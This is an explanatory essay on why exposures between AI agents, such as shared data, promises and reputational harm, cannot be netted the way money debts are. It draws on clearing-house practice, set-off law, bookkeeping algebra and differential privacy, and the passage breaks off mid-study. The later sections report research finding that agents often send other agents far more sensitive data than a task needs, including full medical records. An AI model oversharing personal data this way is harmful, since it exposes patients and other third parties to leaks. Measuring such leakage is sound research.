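# Exposures between AI agents that cannot be netted or offset

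## What does netting do, and what do AI agents owe each other besides money?

Netting replaces debts that run in opposite directions with the difference between them. If a bakery owes a mill 100 and the mill owes the bakery 70, the bakery can settle both debts by paying 30. Banks and energy traders net their dealings every day, and in the larger financial markets a clearing house does it for all the participants together. Netting reduces the amount of cash that has to move and the amount each party loses if another goes bankrupt.

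AI agents are software systems, today mostly running on large language models, that carry out tasks for a person or organisation (the principal) with some freedom in how they do it. Agents have begun to buy services from one another, and some proposals would place a clearing house between them. The resulting money debts can be netted like any others. But an agent that deals with another may also hand over data, take irreversible actions, damage the other's reputation or make promises about how it will behave. Each of these exposes someone to a loss, and often both sides are exposed at once. Judging whether two such exposures cancel as two debts do requires knowing how netting works for money.

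### Gross and net exposure

An exposure is what one party could lose if another fails to perform, makes a mistake or misuses what it holds. With a financial contract, the main risk is non-payment, and the exposure can be measured in money. Suppose a firm has n contracts with the same counterparty, worth V₁ to Vₙ to the firm today. A contract's value is positive if the counterparty owes the firm money and negative if the firm owes the counterparty.

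Now the counterparty goes bankrupt. If every contract stands alone, the firm loses the value of each positive contract and gets no relief from the negative ones, because whoever winds up the bankrupt company will still collect on them. The gross exposure is therefore Σ max(V, 0), the sum of the positive values. (The expression max(V, 0) means V if V is above zero, and zero otherwise.) If the two sides have agreed to net, and the law upholds their agreement, only the overall balance counts, and the net exposure is max(ΣV, 0). The basic inequality of netting is

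max(ΣV, 0) ≤ Σ max(V, 0).

Each V is at most max(V, 0), so ΣV is at most Σ max(V, 0). Every term in Σ max(V, 0) is at least zero, so the sum is also at least zero. The left-hand side is either ΣV or zero, so it never exceeds the right-hand side.

With contracts worth +100, −70 and +20, the gross exposure is 120 and the net exposure is 50. The reduction of 70 equals what the firm owes. In general, the reduction equals the total of the positive values or the total that the firm owes, whichever is smaller. Netting therefore never increases the exposure to a given counterparty, but it reduces it only when there are both positive and negative values. The inequality also assumes that every V is a number in the same currency, which is a safe assumption for money.

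### Four agents and a hub

The netting described so far is bilateral, between two parties. Multilateral netting works across a group and can remove debts that bilateral netting leaves in place.

In a hypothetical example, a clinic (A), a laboratory (B), an insurer (C) and a supplier of medical goods (D) use agents to handle their dealings with one another. At the end of a month, A owes B 100 for tests, B owes C 80 in premiums, C owes A 90 for treatments it covers, C owes D 30 for equipment, and D owes B 20 for checking its products. The gross total is 320. Bilateral netting cannot reduce it, because no two organisations owe each other money.

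A owes B, B owes C and C owes A, so the three could still agree to reduce each of these debts by 80, which would cut the total from 320 to 80 and leave nobody worse off. To cut it further, B would have to collect some of its money directly from C, which never owed it anything, instead of from A and D. A central body becomes useful at that point.

A clearing house can become a party to a trade through a legal process called novation. The contract between the two original parties ends and is simultaneously replaced by two new contracts, one between each party and the clearing house (Steigerwald 2013, *Central Counterparty Clearing*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago primer). A clearing house that does this is called a central counterparty (CCP), and it is the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Some CCPs instead use an open offer, in which the CCP steps in at the instant the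 two traders agree, so the traders never have a contract with each other.

In the example, A now owes 100 to the hub instead of B, and the hub owes B 100. Replacing the other four debts in the same way turns five contracts into ten. Because the hub is a party to all ten, each member can now use ordinary bilateral netting to offset what it owes the hub against what the hub owes it. *Central Clearing Valuation Adjustment* (Armenti and Crépey, 2017) describes this arrangement, in which the clearing house nets together all its transactions with a given member.

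| Member | Owes | Others owe it | After netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clinic) | 100 | 90 | pays 10 |
| B (laboratory) | 80 | 120 | receives 40 |
| C (insurer) | 120 | 80 | pays 40 |
| D (supplier) | 20 | 30 | receives 10 |
| Total | 320 | 320 | 50 in, 50 out |

So 50 changes hands instead of 320. The hub also makes the arrangement safer, for example if the clinic goes bankrupt before paying. Without a hub, B may lose the whole 100, while C must still pay 90 to the clinic's estate. If B was counting on that 100 to pay the 80 it owes C, C may go unpaid too. With the hub, the clinic's shortfall is 10, and B still receives its 40.

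Financial authorities have relied heavily on this mechanism since the crisis of 2007–09. G20 leaders agreed in 2009 that all standardised derivatives should go through CCPs, which had kept working after Lehman Brothers failed. *Central clearing* (2015), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that by 2014 CCPs cleared more than half of outstanding derivatives by face value, almost double the 2009 share.

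### Margin, and what netting costs

The hub in the example owes B 40 and D 10 whether or not A and C pay, so its books balance only as long as everyone meets their obligations. Steigerwald notes that when a CCP steps in, the risk of default moves to the CCP and concentrates there rather than disappearing.

CCPs protect themselves chiefly with margin, collateral that a party must post in proportion to the risk it brings. For variation margin, the CCP revalues every position at current prices at least once a day, collects from the members whose positions have lost value and pays those whose positions have gained. Initial margin covers losses the CCP may take if prices move against it in the days after a member stops paying, while it is still auctioning or selling off that member's positions. Armenti and Crépey compute initial margin from the distribution of possible losses over that period,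 for instance as the loss that would be exceeded only with some small, stated probability.

All members also contribute to a default fund, which backs up the margin. According to BIS, losses usually come first out of the failed member's margin, then out of its own share of the fund. The other members' shares and the CCP's own capital are used next, in an order that varies between CCPs, and in the extreme case the CCP can call on members for more. Margin is thus close to a loan, which a member gets back if it keeps its promises. A contribution to the default fund is riskier, because a member can lose it when another member fails.

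The four agents' fixed debts would need no daily revaluation. But a CCP can set variation margin only on a position that has a price, and initial margin only if it can estimate roughly how far that price might move. These requirements make an exposure such as a leaked patient file hard to margin.

Sending only some dealings to the hub can also undo netting between two parties. Suppose one bank owes another 60 on interest-rate swaps, and the second owes the first 50 on credit derivatives. After netting, the first bank owes 10 and has no exposure to the second. If only the swaps move to a CCP, the first bank owes the CCP 60 and has a claim of 50 on the second bank, all of which it could lose. CCPs typically clear by class of asset, and economists disagree about whether the gain from multilateral netting outweighs this loss. BIS cites an estimate by Duffie and colleagues that mandatory clearing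 raised the need for collateral by about 30%, though the need fell when CCPs cleared several products in several markets. A hub that took in only the money side of agents' dealings would also split those dealings, which would matter if the non-money side could have offset anything.

### How agents already deal with one another

The clinic and its partners are invented, but the tools their agents would need exist. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) sorts them by function. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to databases and other software. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and coordinate a task, which is the technical core of one agent hiring another. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) links a purchase to what the user authorised. In November 2026, rival AI companies were reportedly drawing up more common protocols (PYMNTS,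 *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026).

The most widely used of the new payment standards is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, describes how it works. An agent requests something, such as a data file, from a web server. The server responds with a price, using a long-unused status code in the web's basic protocol ("402 Payment Required"). The agent repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay, and an intermediary checks the signature and puts the payment on a blockchain. By value, 99.6% of these payments are in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. USDC is fungible, meaning that any unit can stand in for any other, so these payments are well suited to netting.

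Large firms have begun to support payments between agents. Mastercard launched a service for agents to pay one another in June 2026. One of its examples is a logistics agent that pays for freight, loading-bay access and warehouse handling as a shipment moves. Mastercard (2026) promised guaranteed settlement but did not mention netting. In July the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new body with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe, had taken charge of x402.

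The four-agent example is somewhat ahead of practice, since the sums agents pay this way are still small. Hodge counted about $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025, spread over 198.9 million transactions of about 26 cents each on average. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with hardly any customers left $25.6 million, about half the total. Of that, between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like the work of agents rather than ordinary scripts. The lower figure may be too low, because the test would count an agent that keeps buying one service at one price as a script.

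In two recent papers, AI agents pay each other for information and services. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes a risk-monitoring agent that needs fresh prices for collateral that has become volatile. It requests them from another agent, checks that the seller is on an approved list and that the fee is under its spending cap, pays, and files the signed delivery record with its report. Gong also stresses that the legal principal remains a human or an institution, so the 100 that A owes B is the clinic's debt, not its software's. In Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues' *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a set of scenarios from Google DeepMind, one robot pays another to do a job nearby, and the second robot buys information from a third agent to check whether the price is fair. Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, thinks such dealings may grow first in purchases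 between businesses, because explicit rules tend to govern them, according to PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026).

Netting is of limited use for x402 because the buyer pays before the server delivers, so no debt builds up and any exposure concerns delivery. Some sellers batch many purchases into one payment, but that only adds up payments going in the same direction. Netting is useful where agents buy on account and settle later, as the four are assumed to do here. Paying at once has its own problem. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* points out that when money passes through chains of agents paying other agents, there is no established way to unwind a payment that went wrong.

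Clearing hubs for agents have so far only been proposed. In June 2026, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan still called clearing the missing layer of agent commerce, and they proposed a clearing protocol that mainly decides whether an agent did what it agreed to do.

### Four exposures that are not money

Suppose that during the same month the four agents also ran up some exposures of other kinds, each with an opposite number.

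The clinic and the laboratory have each given the other 1,000 confidential records. The clinic sent patient files along with its samples, and the laboratory sent earlier patients' results for comparison. Either could leak or misuse the records it received.

The insurer's agent deleted the supplier's only stock ledger while clearing out a shared folder. The supplier's agent was buying equipment for the insurer and placed a wrong order, which the seller will not refund.

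B and C are also in a dispute, and each has published a false bad rating of the other. Agents can publish ratings in registries that follow ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain. These registries also let agents register and look up agents they don't know before doing business with them.

Finally, A promised not to train any AI model on B's data, and B promised not to pass A's data on to anyone else.

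None of these pairs clearly cancels. The records look like the easiest case, with 1,000 out and 1,000 in. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, but that doesn't show whether A and B now have as little to fear from each other as two debtors whose equal debts have cancelled. For the ledger and the order, it is hard to say what to subtract from what. A false rating harms its victim through what third parties do after reading it, and they owe nothing to either side. Nobody has yet broken either of the two promises.

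## What must two obligations have in common before they can cancel?

Two equal debts can cancel without harm because paying both leaves the parties exactly where paying neither would. If a bakery pays a mill 100 and the mill pays 100 back, neither is richer or poorer. Most things that people owe each other don't work this way. If two surgeons have promised to operate on each other and agree to drop both promises, neither gets treated. Lawyers have long used the tests for set-off, the legal right to discharge one's own debt by deducting what the creditor owes in return, to decide which obligations can cancel as equal debts do.

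### The legal tests

The clearest statement of these tests is in UNIDROIT's *Set-Off*, a chapter of the Principles of International Commercial Contracts. UNIDROIT is an intergovernmental institute in Rome that drafts model rules for private law. Under Article 8.1 of the Principles, a party may set off what it owes if five conditions hold:

- Each party owes the other, in the same capacity.
- They owe each other money, or other performances of the same kind.
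- The party that sets off is already entitled to perform its own obligation.
- The other party's obligation is ascertained, meaning that both its existence and its amount are settled.
- The other party's obligation is due.

*Set-Off* (Berger 2005) derives the last three conditions from set-off being both a way to pay and a way to collect without a court. A debtor who deducts 70 has in effect collected the 70 that the creditor owed. The debtor must be entitled to perform, because a debtor can't force payment on a creditor before the contract allows it. A party also can't collect money without a court if the other side disputes the debt or doesn't yet have to pay it. UNIDROIT also rules out set-off against a purely moral debt, because no court would enforce it.

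European legal systems largely agree on these tests, according to the encyclopedia entry *Set-Off* (Zimmermann, 2012). English law allows set-off only between money claims, though in practice most set-off elsewhere is between money claims too.

UNIDROIT illustrates the "same capacity" condition with a group of companies. A sells machinery to B for 600,000 yen, and B sells goods to A's subsidiary C for 500,000 yen. B can't deduct the 500,000 from what it owes A, even if A owns all of C, because C is a separate legal person. With AI agents, the parties to compare are the principals. Two clinics that use the same agent are still two parties, so a debt owed to one can't be set off against a debt owed by the other.

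"Of the same kind" is a looser requirement than "fungible". UNIDROIT gives the example of an oil producer that must deliver 1,500 tonnes of crude a month by pipeline to a customer that must deliver 1,000 tonnes a week by road. The two oils come from different places and are not quite alike, but they could be used in the same way, so the companies may set off their obligations if they owe each other oil. Wines from the same vineyard but different years may also be of the same kind, even though one bottle can't simply replace another.

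Shares in the same company can be of different kinds. In another illustration, one shareholder holds ordinary shares and the other holds redeemable preferred shares. They owe each other debts, and an earlier contract lets them pay in shares of equal value. UNIDROIT still doesn't allow set-off, because a promise of equal value doesn't make two things the same kind.

Debts in different currencies, such as dollars and euros, can cancel only if the currencies can be freely converted and the contract does not require payment in a particular one. If a cork maker owes a wine producer 200,000 dollars, the producer need not accept a deduction for corks priced in a currency that cannot be freely converted, because the corks' price in dollars is too hard to establish. UNIDROIT would treat cash and easily convertible securities like two currencies. Berger doubts that this would work in practice, because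 the two obligations are so different in nature.

Set-off is unavailable if either obligation is personal. UNIDROIT gives no example, but the surgeons' promises would presumably qualify, as would a commission to a particular painter.

The most disputed condition is that the claim must be ascertained. Suppose someone sells a yacht for 300,000 euros and also owes the buyer damages for a separate wrong. Both accept that the harm occurred, but nobody has fixed the amount of the damages. Under the UNIDROIT rules, the damages and the price can't yet be set off against each other. French law also requires the claim to be ascertained, because set-off there takes effect automatically once two suitable debts exist, but German law does not.

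The CISG Advisory Council's *Set-off under the CISG* (2018), an expert opinion on the UN convention on international sales, would let a party deduct an estimate at its own risk. A buyer who withholds 50,000 euros for a loss that turns out to be 40,000 has been late in paying the other 10,000. Zimmermann would also drop the requirement that the amount be certain, provided that nobody could raise set-off late in a lawsuit to cause delay. Berger thinks the practical difference is small, because a court that rules on both claims will have fixed the amount before it makes the deduction. All of them assume that the amount can be determined eventually, so they disagree about who should bear the risk until then.

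### What agreement can and cannot cure

The UNIDROIT rules allow a claim to be set off before its amount is settled if both claims come from the same contract. If a carrier asks for 35,000 roubles for transporting turkeys and a hundred of them died through its fault, the customer may set off the loss before it has been calculated. A pianist whose piano arrives two days before a concert instead of the promised five may likewise deduct the agreed penalty for delay, even if the carrier disputes the amount. UNIDROIT's reason is that claims from one contract are easy to identify and quick to settle together. In both cases, though, the harm has already become a claim for money, which the pianist's contract ensured by setting a penalty in advance.

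Parties can also go beyond the default rules by agreeing to set off obligations that fail the tests, to make set-off automatic on a fixed date, or to include more than two parties, as in multilateral netting. Zimmermann notes that they usually make such agreements because one of the normal conditions is missing.

Close-out netting, common in financial contracts, supplies several missing conditions at once. If one side defaults, all outstanding obligations fall due immediately, and each becomes an obligation to pay its estimated current value. The parties then net these sums. An EU directive protects close-out netting clauses even in insolvency. The clauses depend on someone being able to estimate each contract's current value.

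An agreement to offset debts is much weaker against people who never agreed to it. McKesson, a distributor, owed the drug company Orexigen 6.9 million dollars, while Orexigen owed 9.1 million to a McKesson subsidiary (*Third Circuit Confirms Triangular Setoffs Are Unenforceable in Bankruptcy*, *Banking Law Journal*). The contract let McKesson deduct one debt from the other. After Orexigen went bankrupt, the bankruptcy court accepted that the clause was enforceable under state law, but held that a contract can't supply the strict mutuality that US bankruptcy law requires (Bailey Glasser, *Third Circuit Signals Possible Limitations On Setoff Rights*). A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021 (Jones Day, *First Impressions Third Circuit Scuttles Triangular Setoff in Bankruptcy*, 2021).

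With the deduction, the McKesson group would have had 2.2 million at risk. Without it, McKesson had to pay its 6.9 million, and the subsidiary had a claim of 9.1 million on a bankrupt company. The ruling protected Orexigen's other creditors because, as Zimmermann points out, every set-off in insolvency leaves less for everyone else. A central counterparty (CCP) avoids McKesson's problem because novation makes the CCP itself a party to each debt.

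The law also protects some claims from set-off so that the money reaches the person it is meant for. In most European legal systems, people who deliberately cause harm must pay their victim even if the victim owes them money. The CISG Advisory Council adds that many laws protect civil servants' salaries and pensions in the same way.

Even a valid agreement only releases the claims the parties have against each other. The surgeons can free each other from their promises, but no contract between them will cure either one. If two building firms injure a passer-by, they can waive what they owe each other, but this does not change what they owe the passer-by.

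### Why money has inverses

The same distinctions appear in mathematics. Ellerman (2014), in *On Double-Entry Bookkeeping*, sets out the algebra that bookkeepers have used for over five centuries, mostly without knowing it. An account is a pair of numbers [d // c], a debit and a credit, neither of them negative. Here d can stand for what others owe a party and c for what it owes them. Two accounts are added side by side:

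[x // y] + [w // z] = [x + w // y + z].

Two accounts [x // y] and [w // z] are equal if their cross-sums match, that is, if x + z = y + w. Subtracting the same amount from both sides of an account therefore gives an equal account. The clinic in the four-agent example was owed 90 and itself owed 100, so its account is [90 // 100]. Subtracting 90 from both sides gives [0 // 10], which is the 10 it pays after netting.

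Swapping the two sides of an account gives its inverse, the account that cancels it:

[x // y] + [y // x] = [x + y // x + y] = [0 // 0].

Every account has an inverse, so any money position can be brought back to zero by adding the opposite one.

Ellerman then extends the method to things without a common unit by replacing each number with a list. In his example, a firm's assets are 9,000 dollars, 40 finished widgets and 50 half-widgets, written (9000, 40, 50), with a column for each kind of thing. The books still balance without any prices, but amounts cancel only within a column. If the firm is owed 40 widgets and owes 100 half-widgets, both obligations stay on the books, whatever their value. At Ellerman's prices of 100 dollars per widget and 40 per half-widget, each comes to 4,000 dollars, so they cancel in money. Two obligations meet the "same kind" test if they belong in the same column,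 and they meet the rule on convertible currencies if a price connects their columns.

### Knowledge and promises have none

Prices don't help if the things in a column, such as knowledge, have no inverse. If a party knows a set of facts K and learns a set M, it then knows everything in either set, which is the union K ∪ M. As long as the party forgets nothing, the set of facts it knows can only grow or stay the same. Learning a fact a second time adds nothing, unlike receiving 100 a second time, which brings the total to 200.

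Suppose we record such a set, K, in Ellerman's accounts, using union in place of addition. Let ∅ be the empty set and U the set of all facts. Then [K // ∅] equals [U // U], because K ∪ U and ∅ ∪ U are both U. [U // U] also equals [∅ // ∅], because both cross-sums are again U. A party that knows K would therefore have the same balance as one that knows nothing, so the method can make knowledge cancel only by treating all states of knowledge as the same.

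*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) offers a better model, from computer security. It assigns every file and user to a security class and writes A → B if information in class A may flow into class B. When a program combines information from A and B, the result belongs to a class A ⊕ B, the lowest class that both may flow into. In a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, a file that mixes medical and financial data may go only to places cleared for both. Adding criminal records restricts the file further, and no added data can make it less sensitive.

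A short proof shows that this holds in general. Let L be the lowest class, from which information may flow anywhere, and suppose that some class B cancels A, so that A ⊕ B = L. Denning requires that A → A ⊕ B, because information must be able to flow into any combination that includes it. So A → L. L → A also holds, because L may flow anywhere, and in this model two classes that may flow into each other are the same class. Hence A = L, which means that only information that needs no protection has an inverse.

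A promise not to do something limits a party to a smaller set of actions, and a further promise limits it to the actions that both allow. Because the intersection of two sets is never larger than either one, a new promise cannot restore an option that an earlier one removed. To get that option back, the party needs a release from the person to whom it made the promise. Knowledge likewise cannot be reversed by adding an opposite fact, only by deleting or forgetting something.

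All this describes states but not the harm they do. A party that learns a thousand people's blood groups has gained more facts than one that learns a single psychiatric diagnosis, but the diagnosis may do more damage. Combinations of facts also matter. Denning gives the example of a database that protects names, salaries and name-salary pairs separately, since either list alone may reveal little. She also sets aside covert channels, such as information a program reveals through the load it puts on a computer.

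An exposure is a possible loss, so it also depends on how likely misuse is and how much damage it would do. Both can fall even though knowledge only grows, for instance when a secret goes out of date. The lack of an inverse means only that adding something opposite can't restore the earlier state. The opposite exposure might still make a loss less likely or smaller.

### Netting systems assume sameness

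Designers of netting systems generally take for granted that the things being netted are the same. *TradeMech* (Aronoff, Townsend and Virza, 2026) states this assumption explicitly, limiting its method to markets that trade "one or two homogeneous fungible objects", such as a government bond and money. The method addresses a weakness of existing systems, in which multilateral netting usually changes who bears the risk of a default. A central counterparty (CCP) takes on the risk itself. Trade compression, another common technique, replaces "i owes j and j owes k" with "i owes k", so k now depends on i, with whom it may never have dealt.

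TradeMech starts with ordinary bilateral netting, then divides each trader's remaining flows into a part where inflow equals outflow and an excess. Finally, it arranges all the flows into chains, which run from a net sender to a net receiver, and cycles, which return to where they began. No bonds move in a cycle. In one worked example, three traders are each due to receive 2 bonds and pass on 2. Only the price differences remain to be settled, so two traders pay 4.24 and 2.82 and the third receives 7.06.

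The method could work like this for the four agents' money debts. The 80 that the clinic (A), the laboratory (B) and the insurer (C) could already cancel among themselves is removed as a cycle. Four chains remain: C pays D 10, A pays B 10, C pays B 20 through D, and C pays B 10 through A. These payments total 50, as with the hub. But every party must lock its payment in escrow beforehand. If C fails to lock the 20 that runs through D, C owes D that amount again under the original debt, and D still has to pay B. D bears this risk, as it did when it chose to deal with C.

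Every step requires the units owed to be interchangeable. D can drop out of the middle of a chain because the 20 it was due to receive is interchangeable with the 20 it was due to pay. If A owed B money, B owed C a laboratory report and C owed A a repair, the three obligations would also form a circle, but nothing would cancel, because each belongs in a different column of Ellerman's lists and no column would contain two opposite entries. The escrow also needs something that a party can hand over in advance, such as a bond, which rules out future good behaviour.

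### Five reasons why an exposure may not cancel

Two opposite exposures may fail to cancel for any of five reasons, which follow from the legal tests and the algebra. It helps to distinguish them because their remedies differ.

| Reason | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| No common unit | The exposures are of different kinds, and no price connects them | A market price, or an agreed conversion into money |
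| No inverse | An opposite exposure adds to the first or leaves it as it was | Reversing the original act, if that is possible |
| A different injured party | The person who stands to lose is not the person who owes | Novation, or the injured person's consent |
| An unknown amount | Nobody can yet say how much to deduct | A judgment, an agreed figure, or an estimate at one's own risk |
| Performance is itself the point | Cancelling leaves both sides without what they wanted | Nothing, as long as they still want it |

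Several of these obstacles can apply at once, and removing one leaves the others in place. A court can fix the amount of the injured passer-by's damages, but the two building firms still can't set that claim off between themselves, because it belongs to the passer-by. Even if the surgeons priced their operations and the prices matched, cancelling the obligations would leave both without the surgery they need.

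## Can one disclosure of data cancel another?

Unlike a debtor who hands over money, a clinic that sends out a patient's file still has the file, and the recipient can copy it any number of times. In the four-agent example, the clinic (A) and the laboratory (B) each gave the other 1,000 records. Two opposing debts of 1,000 would cancel out, but the exchange of records increased the number of copies from 2,000 to at least 4,000.

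Suppose two organisations each hold 1,000 records, all 2,000 belonging to different people, and they swap copies. Each has a 1% chance a year of leaking any given record it holds, independently of the other. Before the swap, the two could expect to leak 20 people's records a year between them. Afterwards both hold every record, so the chance that a given record leaks is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and the expected number of victims rises to almost 40. Netting the 1,000 records one organisation disclosed against the 1,000 it received would put the increase at zero.

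Sending the files back doesn't help, because the clinic never lost them and the laboratory may have kept a copy. The laboratory could help by deleting the files, but the clinic would need some way to check that it had.

The people at risk are patients, who belong to neither organisation. Like the passer-by whom the two building firms injured, they keep their claims whatever the clinic and the laboratory agree. A patient whose diagnosis leaks is not helped by a stranger's blood test being equally exposed. Courts sometimes award damages for lost control of data, but that money belongs to the patient.

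Mutual exposure may help by deterring deliberate misuse. If the laboratory sold the clinic's files, the clinic could retaliate with the laboratory's. This threat would not deter outside thieves or prevent mistakes, and carrying it out would mainly hurt the laboratory's patients, who did nothing wrong.

Data sent in return can make the first disclosure worse. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, a 2025 study of groups of AI agents, gave each agent a table that was harmless by itself, such as one matching ID numbers to names and another matching those numbers to products. Someone who questioned several agents could link the tables and infer private facts that no single agent held. The same could happen here if some patients appear in both sets of records. If the clinic's files match names to patient numbers and the laboratory's match those numbers to test results, both organisations can match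 names to results after the swap.

### Privacy loss adds up

A and B could have kept their records in-house and let their agents answer each other's questions about them. But even answers that look harmless can reveal information about individuals. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's health cover and regularly learns how many employees are receiving prenatal care. If the count goes up on the day someone joins the company, the two anonymous totals together reveal something about that person.

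Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to every answer, so that no answer depends much on any one person. Let x and x′ be two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the procedure that produces the noisy answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible answer y,

e^(−ε) ≤ P[M(x) = y] / P[M(x′) = y] ≤ e^ε.

At ε = 0 the ratio is always 1, so the answers reveal nothing about anyone and are useless. At ε = 0.5, any given answer is at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely under one version of a person's record as under the other. Suppose an outsider knows everyone else's records and thinks there is a 10% chance that the one remaining patient has diabetes. A single answer at ε = 0.5 can raise that to 15.5% at most. For a question such as "how many patients have diabetes?", noise with a standard deviation of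 about 2.8 patients is enough to guarantee this limit.

The basic composition theorem covers several answers. If the noise in each is independent, the probability of getting a particular series of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio for the whole series is therefore at most

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ × … × e^εₖ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ),

so the values of ε add up. Now suppose B asks three questions about A's data at ε = 0.5 each, and A asks one about B's data at ε = 1. The table shows what someone who sees all four answers could learn about a patient, again starting from a 10% guess.

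| Whose data includes the patient? | Bound on ε | The 10% guess can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 33% |
| Only B's | 1 | 23% |
| Both | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 58% |

For patients in both datasets, the two figures add, giving 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Netting would give 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is not the right bound for any patient in either dataset.

However, a single answer can mislead. Steinke defines the privacy loss of an answer as the logarithm of the ratio above, with the true dataset in the numerator. This loss is negative when the noise makes the wrong version of a person's record look more likely. That is the closest the theory comes to a negative disclosure, but the average loss is never below zero, because the answers come from the true data and so tend to point towards it.

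For a count with normally distributed noise, we can calculate how quickly repeated answers reveal the truth. If the noise has standard deviation σ and one person can change the count by 1, the privacy loss is also normally distributed, with mean ρ = 1/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ. With σ = 2, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so about 40% of single answers favor the wrong conclusion about that person. Over k such answers, the mean and variance both grow k-fold. The combined evidence favors the wrong conclusion only 16% of the time after 16 answers and 2% after 64.

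The same arithmetic sometimes allows a tighter bound than the simple sum. The average loss from each answer is small, and the random part of the total loss over k answers grows only with the square root of k. Steinke proves that the sum is the best possible bound if it must hold without exception. But in his example, the worst case requires all k noise terms to fall on the same side, which happens with probability 2^(−k). If a small probability δ of exceeding the bound is acceptable, a result called advanced composition applies. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states a version in which the bound, for small ε, grows with √(k log(1/δ)) instead of k. Asking 100 times as many questions then multiplies the bound by about 10.

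The advanced bound doesn't help with B's three questions, because with δ at one in a million the square root alone is 6.4, while the simple sum is 3. With many questions, the advanced bound grows much more slowly than the simple sum. Another question never lowers either bound, whichever direction the question goes.

These figures apply only to noisy answers. A file sent unaltered contains no noise, so an output that is certain under one version of the data is impossible under another, and the privacy loss is infinite. The actual swap of 1,000 records therefore has an infinite bound in both directions, and subtracting one bound from the other gives no defined value.

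### A budget that nobody can refill

Because losses add up, an organisation can set a limit on the total ε for a dataset, known as a privacy budget, and stop answering when it reaches that limit. In *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021) built a system that manages this budget as a computing resource, alongside processors and memory. They extended Kubernetes, a widely used program that allocates a data centre's machines to jobs. They had to redesign the allocation method because the privacy budget a job uses can't be reused when the job ends, as a processor can.

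Their system splits incoming data into blocks, such as one day's data, and gives each block the same total budget. That total is always the sum of four parts: what jobs have consumed, what the system has allocated to jobs but they have not yet consumed, what is available now, and what the system is holding back for later jobs. When the consumed part reaches the total, the system withdraws the block. New data brings a new budget but doesn't replenish the budgets of old blocks.

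If the clinic gave its 1,000 records a privacy budget of 3, the laboratory's three questions would leave 1.5. The clinic's own question about the laboratory's data would not restore any of that budget. Luo and colleagues also assume that the programmers whose jobs use the data can be trusted to use only the budget the system grants them. Two separate organisations can't count on that, so the clinic would have to keep the records and add the noise itself.

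In *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, Google researchers Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) doubt that budgets work in ordinary use. They point out that analysts usually ask dozens of exploratory questions before they know what they are looking for, and estimate that one analyst could easily reach ε = 50 in a single session, even with the tighter composition rules. The permitted ratio is then e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, which guarantees practically nothing. Monitoring the total without enforcing a ceiling doesn't solve the problem, because the total soon becomes meaningless. Starting a new budget every day keeps the numbers small but doesn't in itself protect people any better.

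The objection is serious for agents, which can ask questions much faster than human analysts. It also makes ε hard to use as a measure of harm, since Amin and colleagues note that some uses with a total ε of 50 may be acceptable while others clearly are not. But the objection does not support netting. If budgets run out too fast to be useful, that is because losses add up, and questions in the other direction would only use up a second budget.

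Patients who appear in both datasets pose a further difficulty, because somebody has to know that they are the same people to work out their total of 2.5. Amin and colleagues observe that differential privacy often requires an organisation to keep identifiers it could otherwise discard. A and B would have to match their patients, which would itself reveal who had been to both.

### How much agents disclose

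Agents often send each other far more data than a task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned an appointment confirmation with no private data in it, but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent that was only supposed to verify something.

To measure how common this is, the researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario held 29 sensitive facts, of which the task needed three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each worked through every scenario as a pair of agents, with one agent delegating to the other. The researchers counted a leak whenever at least one unneeded fact appeared.

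Messages between the agents leaked data in 68.8% of 4,979 runs, compared with 27.2% for the final outputs. In 41.7% of runs, the final output was clean but a message or the agents' shared memory was not, so checking only the output would have missed the leak. In healthcare, 87.1% of runs leaked data through messages. Leak rates ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

The leak rates were almost the same in the half of the scenarios without an attacker, at 69.3% for messages and 26.6% for outputs, so attackers were not the main cause. A smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attackers, found message leaks in only 28–35% of runs. Differences in the tasks or the set-up probably explain this gap. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute it to attacks, but their own figures for the attack-free scenarios rule that out.

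These are rates of over-sharing, and the researchers don't claim that each case was a breach. Both agents belonged to one system, where sharing an unneeded fact may do no harm. Between a clinic and an outside laboratory, the same message would give the record to another organisation. In a trial of 120 scenarios, a program that removed unneeded facts from messages and memory cut leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%.

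Another study, *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), looked at whole conversations between agents that act for different people. It used ten invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each. In each conversation, an agent acting for one of them contacted a second agent, which played a role such as a landlord or psychiatrist and had another person's facts in its memory. Pairing each person with the nine others across 49 tasks gave 4,410 conversations. GPT-5 had labelled in advance which facts were appropriate to share in each task.

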